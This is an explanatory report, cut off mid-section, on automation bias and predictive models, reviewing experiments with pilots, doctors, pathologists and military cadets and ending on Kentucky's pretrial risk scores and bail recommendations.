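# Automation bias and predictive models: when people defer to a forecast and when it directs their attention

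## What automation bias is, and two ways to use a forecast

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other available evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, where pilots shared the monitoring of flights with computers, and have since looked for it in medicine, public administration, hiring and national security. Predictive models have broadened the subject. They use an organisation's records about a person or place to estimate the chance of a later event, such as a defendant missing a court date or a patient deteriorating overnight. In many of these settings, the model supplies a number or a warning, and a judge, caseworker, doctor or police officer makes the final decision.

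The arrangement relies on the person to catch at least some of the model's mistakes. It fails when people follow a forecast despite other evidence in front of them that should have made them doubt it. It also fails when they ignore a forecast that is better than their own judgement, though this problem is less well known.

### The errors and their names

Later work often cites a definition of automation bias by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who studied pilots in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes their definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The definition covers two kinds of error, and a single setting can illustrate both.

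Suppose a hospital doctor uses prescribing software that suggests doses and warns of dangerous drugs. The software suggests a standard dose for a patient whose chart records failing kidneys. The doctor has the chart open but orders the dose anyway. This is a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice despite available contrary evidence. On another day, the software gives no warning about a drug the patient is allergic to. The allergy is on the chart, but without a warning the doctor doesn't check. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is called an omission error.

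Complacency is a lapse in supervision. The same doctor, with six other patients waiting, stops checking whether the software works properly because it has worked for months. When its link to the laboratory fails, he does not notice that its suggestions are now based on last week's blood results. This is complacency whether or not it leads to harm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give a model's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. After seeing the software miss one dangerous combination, the doctor dismisses its warnings for the rest of the year, although it catches more dangerous combinations than he does.

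Researchers disagree about where complacency ends and automation bias begins. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, so the allergy case would not count as automation bias under their definition. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of experiments that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention. One paper's rate of automation bias may therefore leave out omission errors that another paper counts. Mosier's wider definition suits predictive models better, because a low score is also an output, and people usually respond to it by not opening the file.

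### When following a wrong answer counts as bias

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count a mistake made with a computer's help as automation bias only if there was evidence against the computer's output. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if his instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if no reading conflicts with it. The evidence must also be within practical reach, meaning that someone with the training the job requires could recognise the conflict, so information that an unreasonable workload puts out of reach does not count. For example, a caseworker with ten minutes for each file may go along with a score more because of staffing than psychology.

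They also distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which people attend to it but follow the system anyway. For the weak form, they cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used simulated prescribing software. In simple scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. Their evidence for the strong form includes a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024. Participants first judged from a stranger's record whether he would cooperate. Among those who thought he was very unlikely to, 6% of the control group cooperated with him, compared with 44% of those given advice to cooperate that was labelled as an AI's. The same advice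 from a human expert had no significant effect.

A sceptic could object that it is sensible for anyone unsure of their own judgement to defer to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly where a system reliably outperforms people on a task they cannot check. But they argue that it can also be biased, and give the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy. He knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, and the applicant has the irregular income typical of gig work. He still accepts the system's high-risk label because the system is usually right. His deference is biased because he knows of a weakness that applies to this applicant. The example does not settle the hard case of a colleague who knows only that the system has a good record.

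### Why agreement does not prove bias

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a tool is right in 900 and wrong in 100. A person working alone is right in 80% of each group. When the person can see the tool's answer, they are right in 95% of the 900 cases and 40% of the 100.

| Correct decisions | Tool right (900 cases) | Tool wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
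| Person with the tool | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Copying the tool every time | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The tool helps overall, since the number of cases the person gets right rises from 800 to 895. But where the tool erred, the person now gets 40 cases wrong that they would have got right without it.

The agreement rate shows almost none of this. Person and tool agree when both are right (855 cases) or both are wrong (60 cases), which is 91.5% of the time. Someone who never made a mistake would agree with the same tool 90% of the time, so an auditor with only those two percentages could not tell which person had the problem. Even a person who never saw the tool's answers would match them in 740 cases. Agreement with wrong answers is better evidence, but it overstates the tool's influence, because in 20 of the 60 shared mistakes the person would have been wrong without the tool.

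The bottom row of the table makes it hard to call the 40 lost cases irrational. Someone who copies the tool every time makes 900 correct decisions, five more than the person who used some judgement. The copier loses all 80 cases in which the tool was wrong and unaided judgement would have been right, but gains all 180 in which the tool was right and unaided judgement would have been wrong. People who can't tell when the tool is wrong do best to follow it every time, even though this will overturn many of their correct judgements. Showing bias therefore requires evidence in the particular case, such as a chart entry or an instrument reading, that should have made the person doubt the advice.

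A fairer test looks only at disagreements. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment on advice from large language models, asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, set aside cases where the two already matched, and measured how often people accepted good advice and resisted bad advice. If people in the worked example change their minds only when they disagree with the tool, they accept its correct answer in 135 of 180 disagreements (75%) and resist its wrong answer in 40 of 80 (50%). The same people are too stubborn in 45 cases and too compliant in 40. The 45 are mistaken overrides, where an override is any decision that departs from the model's output.

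In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) ran a study of this kind with 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's prediction. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it and the true percentage were on the same side of 25%, the minimum that one method of DNA sequencing requires. They counted automation bias when a correct first estimate became wrong after a wrong prediction. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the experts abandoned their own earlier assessment for the AI's in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. Of these changes, 29 helped and 38 did harm. The 38 harmful changes are the source of the study's 7% rate of automation bias.

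Average performance still improved, which was possible because the researchers measured it as distance from the true percentage, and an estimate can move much closer to the truth without crossing the 25% mark. The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts gave way more often than that when they had been right and the AI was wrong. (In the worked example, the 40 lost cases are 4% of the total but half of the cases where the person alone was right and the tool was wrong.) However, the experts never made a second estimate without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between a person's two judgments of the same difficult image.

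People also follow scores for reasons other than trust, although their behavior looks the same from the outside. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision.

### Measuring how far people move

Many forecasts are numbers, and a person can go part of the way towards a number. Researchers often count how frequently people accept advice or switch to it, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, of the usual measures, only the weight of advice extends to numerical estimates:

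weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates the share of tumour cells at 30%, sees a prediction of 70% and settles on 60%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the prediction, and 1 that she adopted it. If she had reacted against it and gone down to 20%, the value would be −0.25. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. Researchers often clip values below 0 or above 1, which can hide strong reactions. One alternative formula uses absolute distances and stays between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of the change. A pathologist who went down to 20% would score about 0.17, as if she had moved slightly towards the advice.

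Rosbach and colleagues report that moving about halfway from one's own estimate toward advice, a weight of 0.5, is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of that estimate. On average, people move only about 30% of the way, but general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI had a mean weight of about 0.54. In a statistical model of Rosbach and colleagues' own study results, the AI's prediction had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's first estimate, and more when time was short.

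None of these numbers can show whether people moved too far. The pathologist who went from 30% to 60% gave the advice a weight of 0.75 whatever the true share of tumour cells is. But if the true share is 75%, she cut her error from 45 points to 15, and if it is 20%, she raised her error from 10 points to 40. Similarly, a weight of 0.3 may reflect algorithm aversion if the model is excellent, or excessive trust if it is poor. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore measures weight and accuracy separately in its forecasting game. It estimates how much weight players give to advice, then uses the actual outcome to calculate the error of the first forecast minus the error of the final one. Forecasts about people are harder to check. A tissue image has a true percentage, but a defendant with a 30% chance of missing court either appears or does not, so it takes many similar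 cases to tell whether 30% was a good estimate.

### How recent reviews describe the evidence

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 quantitative, peer-reviewed studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the studies concern healthcare, five national security, three finance, and three public administration. The most common measure is agreement with incorrect AI recommendations. Unless a study also records what people decide without the tool, this measure includes mistakes they would have made anyway, as the worked example showed.

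The reviewers find over-reliance in many of these settings and name professional experience as the most consistent protection, although experts also over-rely on advice. Three of the studies, however, report no automation bias. In one, on decisions about teachers' contracts, participants followed the algorithm selectively and were readier to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. The other two found that people mainly favoured advice that confirmed what they already thought. Romeo and Conti also treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, and their search terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which probably favours studies that set out to find such effects. Experiments of this sort often supply wrong advice on purpose, so they show what happens when a tool errs, but not how often people at work meet a wrong forecast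 and have the means to see that it is wrong.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that people show automation bias "in some contexts" and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort result resembles weak automation bias, though people paid to label data may simply have decided that accuracy was not worth the effort. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have few long-term studies and little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice. Their report covers general-purpose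 AI such as chatbots, so their conclusions apply only partly to a risk score in a court or a child-welfare office.

### Predictive use and orienting use

Most of this research is about whether people accept an answer, but a forecast can also affect what they look at before they reach one. In this report, "predictive use" means that the forecast replaces the person's own estimate, so their decisions change with the score. "Orienting use" means that the forecast changes which cases, questions or evidence the person examines, but the person still makes the judgement. These are working labels, not established terms.

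The loan officer might see a high-risk score for an applicant whose papers look sound. If he refuses the loan because the score is high, his use of the score is predictive. If he instead responds to the score by asking for a year of bank statements, and then decides based on what they contain, his use is orienting.

Two tests help distinguish deferring to a forecast from using it to direct attention. The first is whether decisions change with the score, which researchers can measure by attaching different scores to identical files or by comparing decisions before and after an office adopts the tool. The second is whether people examine different material, which researchers can trace through the documents people open, the questions they ask, the tests they request or the order in which they take up cases. Romeo and Conti review a study of hiring dashboards that measured how thoroughly participants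 checked the AI's recommendations. More thorough checking improved their decisions.

Neither test is enough alone. Even under orienting use, refusals will rise with the score if high scores lead the officer to check the bank statements and the officer finds debts there. But if high scorers are still refused more often than low scorers whose statements turned out equally clean, the score itself is influencing the decision. Longer examination does not prove that the officer made the judgement either, because the officer may read more pages and still do what the score implies.

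Using a forecast to direct attention can also cause errors, because it draws attention away from other places. Romeo and Conti describe a study of radiologists who read mammograms with heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the regions behind an AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Similarly, an office that reads high-scoring files first can make an omission error if nobody reaches a low-scoring file that needs action.

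One tool can serve both uses on the same day, ordering the queue in the morning and settling a close decision in the afternoon. The form of the output also matters. A risk score ranks cases by the predicted chance of a stated outcome, which helps people decide what to read first, but a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't give the chance itself. A probability, such as 12%, is easier to compare with one's own estimate. An alert interrupts people and points them to one case, and they can easily assume that cases without an alert are fine. A recommendation names an action, usually by applying a threshold to a risk score, and whoever accepts it also accepts someone else's view of which mistakes are worse. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing earlier work by Parasuraman and Manzey, write that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends specific actions rather than only supporting analysis.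 Design researchers similarly distinguish attention signals, which mark a decision as important, from action signals, which indicate what to do. Office rules can erase such differences, as when a manager turns a probability into a recommendation by deciding that every case above 20% gets a home visit.

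## Pilots, physicians and officer cadets given wrong advice

Researchers who measure how often people follow wrong advice usually supply the advice themselves. They give participants a tool designed to be wrong in certain cases, make sure that an instrument or a case file points to the right answer, and count how many people follow the tool. But at work, it may take months to find out which advice was wrong, and longer to establish whether the person who followed it could have known.

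Most of the tools in these experiments classify or diagnose a present condition, such as an engine fire or a disease, so participants can check the output on the spot. Nobody can check a forecast that a defendant will miss court until the hearing. The experiments therefore test deference more directly than they test forecasting. Researchers can identify when someone gives up a right answer for a wrong one, which is hard to do with a 30% risk, but it is unclear how far the same rates apply to risk scores.

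### Students and pilots in flight simulators

The design goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The eight flights included 100 of these events.

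Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that displayed messages about events and instructions for responding to them. The researchers told this group that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no message for six events, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The researchers counted a miss only when a student pressed nothing. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Nine of them obeyed all six, and one obeyed none. The group without the aid provides a baseline for the omission rate but not for the commission rate, because those students could not receive a wrong directive.

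Still, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 events among the 88 on which the aid was right, and lost about six among the 12 on which it was wrong. A student who did only what the aid announced would have scored 88, so the students with the aid did hardly better than that, even though they also had perfectly accurate gauges.

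Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In an earlier simulation by Mosier and colleagues (1992), which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist advised it. With a paper checklist, 25% made the same error, so the automated checklist accounts for at most two-thirds of the errors made with it.

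Skitka and her colleagues then tested several ways of preventing these errors in a second experiment with 144 students. Of these, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs, with the co-pilot helping to monitor the displays. Having a co-pilot made no difference to either kind of error, though the co-pilots also had a stack of multiplication problems to work through. Telling students that they must verify every directive, or printing "Verify" beside each one, made no significant difference either. Training that described omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced the average number of wrong directives that students obeyed to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training. But students with this training missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

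### Doctors with wrong suggestions

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience, and that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. They warn against generalising about experience, because Mosier's group found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

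The mammography experiment used a simulated system that made errors chosen by the researchers, so it cannot show how radiologists perform with a screening system that is usually right. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, has since provided evidence on that. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the trial's results for 105,934 participants. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. These results are compatible with the earlier experiment, because a wrong suggestion can mislead the radiologist who receives it even if the suggestions do more good than harm overall.

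In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional references and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

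Physicians could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The flawed-recommendation group also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

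The loss per wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because only half of the recommendations contained errors. If the score is an average over all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with correct recommendations, the loss on the other three is about 28 points. Some physicians never opened the recommendations, which further reduces the measured effect.

However, because both groups had AI advice, the trial measures the effect of errors in the advice, not the effect of giving doctors AI. If the same physicians would have scored 70% without AI, even the flawed recommendations helped slightly on balance, and the error-free ones added 15 points. If they would have scored 85% unaided, the error-free recommendations added nothing and the flawed ones lowered their scores. The published scores are consistent with both possibilities. The trial also cannot show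 whether the 20-hour course helped, because every participant had taken it.

Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which some physicians had access to GPT-4 and others did not. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them, which looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, although some may have asked it poor questions. According to Sánchez, the evidence that reliance on AI impairs doctors comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

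Rosbach and colleagues avoided one of these limits in their pathology study by not planting any errors. They used a working AI system that counted tumour cells, which they had trained on one set of breast-cancer images and tested on images from three sets, one of them of colorectal cancer. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, as a hospital's system might when another laboratory prepares its slides differently. The 38 harmful reversals, about 7% of the 560 aided estimates, therefore came from the system's own mistakes and outnumbered the 29 helpful ones. Rosbach and colleagues note that their experts were generally reluctant to accept a prediction, right or wrong, that contradicted their first estimate.

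Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This fits with the AI's predictions having more influence when time was short, though with so few cases, a few bad estimates could account for much of the gap. Experts with longer careers relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt surer of their unaided estimates.

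### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Researchers describe military crews who accepted an automated system's wrong classification and others who rejected a correct one. In the 2003 Iraq War, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats although they had noticed that some displays were wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this identification and shot the aircraft down.

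Their own experiment compared future officers with civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed it as an online survey. The civilians were 702 people from a 2022 survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder, with either seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft.

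In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an adviser, and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomised these descriptions and whether the recommendation was right. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide.

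Cadets switched to wrong AI advice about half as often as the civilians did. Cadets switched in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), but those totals include rounds in which the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, a participant's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, so there is little support for the AI part of this explanation. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, whereas the civilians managed 52%, barely better than chance.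 Practice scores did not predict errors in the model either, but people who were close to guessing had little reason to defend their first answers. Some of the civilians' errors may not count as automation bias under the stricter definition, which requires contrary evidence that the person could recognise. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people used an AI chatbot for the first time in that period.

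Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion is doubtful because the count of rejections seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. They counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 rounds, and 516 is roughly the total number of easier rounds in which a cadet had an AI adviser. If about half of the advice was right, cadets "rejected" 229 of some 258 correct recommendations, or nearly 90%, which is implausible as a measure of distrust. The comparison of how the two groups responded to wrong advice does not depend on this figure.

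### Why people follow wrong advice

In her interview with Aviation Today, Skitka explained her results by saying that people like shortcuts and tend to treat computers as authorities. She added that when people share a task, even with a computer, they put in less effort and feel less responsible for the result. The students' questionnaires gave some support to the point about responsibility, since those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Later researchers have developed these ideas into accounts with different predictions.

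Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes automation bias mainly to attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling, and so overlooks evidence that it has failed. If this is right, automation bias should be worst when people are busy and should mostly disappear when they have only one task. Skitka's students missed 41% of unannounced events while steering, which fits this explanation well. But if the aid had led them to shift their attention from the gauges to the target, they should have steered better than the students without it, and they did not. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found automation bias in people with a single task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram. Rosbach's pathologists had a single task too, and the countdown did not make them defer more often.

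In a second account, which Jovchevski and colleagues draw from Mosier and Skitka, people use the automated output as a mental shortcut. They accept it to save the effort of looking for evidence, even when they have time to look. If so, the bias should shrink or vanish once the contrary evidence is in plain view, because accepting the output no longer saves any effort.

Skitka tested this prediction with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story. Each version included the reliability of both sources (for example, 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges). Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Since the versions balanced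 the two sources, a person with no preference for either would average zero.

The average across all students was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students chose it, whether or not it was the computer. A similar study with 69 students and a car's warning system gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in her simulator had obeyed wrong directives because they did not check the gauges, rather than because they checked them and still believed the computer. Reduced checking was also part of the explanation in the prescribing experiment with medical students. In the plane scenario, some students leaned toward the computer and others toward the gauges, and more closed-minded students tended to favour the computer. But the scenarios made the choice unusually easy by giving an exact reliability figure for each source. Pilots and doctors seldom have such figures and must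 judge for themselves which source to believe.

The third explanation is excess trust. People believe the system is better than it is, so they may see contrary evidence and discount it. If this is right, the bias should persist even when people can plainly see the evidence, and it should increase with the system's reputation. The trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues is the best evidence for this explanation, because the AI label alone made the difference. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which most participants expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human aid. Hearing a reason why the automated aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust in it, even though the researchers had told them it had made twice as many errors as the participants themselves.

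Other results fit this account poorly. In the aircraft experiment, neither cadets nor civilians responded significantly differently to an AI adviser and a human one. Cadets did change their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it. Skitka's students underrated their aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were, yet they obeyed most of the wrong ones. However, students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy made more errors, so trust may explain some of the differences between people even if it does not explain the overall error rate.

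The accounts overlap, since Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to excessive trust, which then affects where people direct their attention. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a finding by Skitka's group that may reconcile some of the evidence. Belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people obeyed wrong advice when all the relevant information was easy to see, but effort and attention mattered more when information was harder to obtain. So pilots in a busy cockpit may follow a wrong alert because they have not looked at the gauges, while pathologists may follow a wrong label on a single image because they doubt their own reading of it. Making the evidence easier to see would help the pilots but do little for the pathologists.

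### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may follow advice about one person and ignore the same advice about another, which none of these accounts predicts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found evidence of this in three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants overrode the algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, which is the opposite of automation bias. But they also followed advice selectively when it matched an ethnic stereotype, as in the decisions about teachers with Moroccan-sounding and Dutch names that Romeo and Conti's review describes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

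An experiment that measures only how often people follow advice can miss bias in whom they apply it to. Suppose school heads receive low scores for 100 minority teachers and 100 majority teachers with equally good records. They act on the scores of 40 minority teachers and 20 majority teachers. The overall rate is 30%, which might pass for healthy scepticism. Researchers would find the bias only if they compared matched files that differ in the teacher's name. The bias can persist even when every score is correct, because the heads would still act on accurate warnings more often for minority teachers.

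In such a case, the score gives the heads an official-looking reason for a decision they were already inclined to make, so they are not deferring to the algorithm in the usual sense. Encouraging them to rely more on their own judgement could make matters worse, because the bias is in that judgement. Selective adherence is more troubling for risk scores than for cockpit alarms because a score about a named teacher, tenant or defendant can easily call up a stereotype, which a gauge in the red zone does not.

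### Why the measured rates differ so widely

Much of the difference between the experiments comes from what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Wrong directives obeyed | Six wrong directives per student | 65% |
| Skitka | Unannounced events missed | Six unannounced events per student | 41% (3% without the aid) |
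| Qazi and colleagues | Loss in diagnostic score | Comparison with error-free AI advice | 14.0 points |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right estimates that became wrong after a wrong prediction | All aided estimates, including those with good predictions | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Switches to wrong AI advice | All easier rounds with an AI adviser | Cadets 3.9%, civilians 9.0% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Switches to wrong AI advice | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted | Cadets 8.3%, civilians 18.2% |

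In the aircraft experiment, the rate at which cadets gave way to wrong advice depends heavily on the denominator. They did so in 3.9% of all rounds with an AI adviser and 8.3% of those in which the adviser was wrong. But there were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could change a cadet's mind only if the cadet had first been right. If cadets were first right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, they gave way in about 11% of the rounds in which they could have been misled. The same rough calculation for civilians gives 35%.

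Rosbach and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical software increases the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, not the share of doctors who follow wrong advice. If doctors would have been wrong in 20% of cases without the advice, they would be wrong in about 25% with it. The same paper cites earlier medical studies in which wrong advice overturned a right answer in 6% to 11% of cases.

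The experiments also differ in how often the tool was wrong. Skitka's aid erred on 12 of 100 events, while the advisers in the medical trial and the aircraft experiment were wrong about half the time for the participants who received errors. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Someone who notices a tool making a mistake every few minutes has good reason to keep checking it. An experiment with many planted errors may therefore underestimate how readily people follow a rare error at work, although rare errors also give them fewer chances to be misled.

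In the two experiments with the lowest rates, on pathology and aircraft, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Skitka's students had not formed an answer beforehand. Answering first probably gives people something to defend, and it forces them to look at the evidence at least once. But the tasks and participants differed in so many other ways that the comparison can only suggest this.

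The effort needed to check the advice also matters. To notice the monitoring aid's errors, students had to look away from a moving target repeatedly and scan the gauges, for more than an hour. The aircraft task lasted minutes and showed everything on one screen. Participants in most of these studies also had little to lose. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total. Judges and caseworkers have far more reason to check the evidence, because a mistake could detain the wrong person or leave a child in danger. They also have more reason to worry about how it will look if they overrule a warning that turns out to be right.

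## Bail judges: risk scores compared with explicit recommendations

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, and on what conditions. If the judge requires money bail, a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

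If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake may be reported in the newspaper, but nobody can ever know whether someone the judge jailed would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Bail is therefore a good place to study whether people follow a forecast because they believe it or because it protects them from blame.

### From a score to a recommendation

A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Researchers call both pretrial misconduct. Between March 2011 and mid-2013, Kentucky calculated its score from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, which McKay reproduces. A pending case adds 7 points, more than twice as many as any other answer. A defendant with a pending case (7), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no settled local address (2)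 scores 13. If he also has no verified means of support (1), he scores 14.

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of booking, a court officer called a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could give the risk level but not the score, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

To turn a risk level into a recommendation, someone has to choose the level at which a defendant should pay bail or stay in jail. In Kentucky, the legislature chose it. A law that took effect on 8 June 2011, after the number of prisoners had grown for years, recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

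About 90% of cases scored below the legislature's cut-off of 14 for recommending release, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match the judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4. The recommendation therefore depended on a view about how many people Kentucky should hold before trial, which a forecast cannot determine.

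### What changed in June 2011

Courts usually adopt a score and a recommendation together, so researchers cannot tell which of them changed the judges' decisions. In Kentucky, judges already had the scores when a new law added recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this sequence to separate the two effects, with records of about 131,000 first bail decisions. If a recommendation affects decisions only through the information it carries, the law should have changed nothing, because a judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing more from the law's recommendation to release them.

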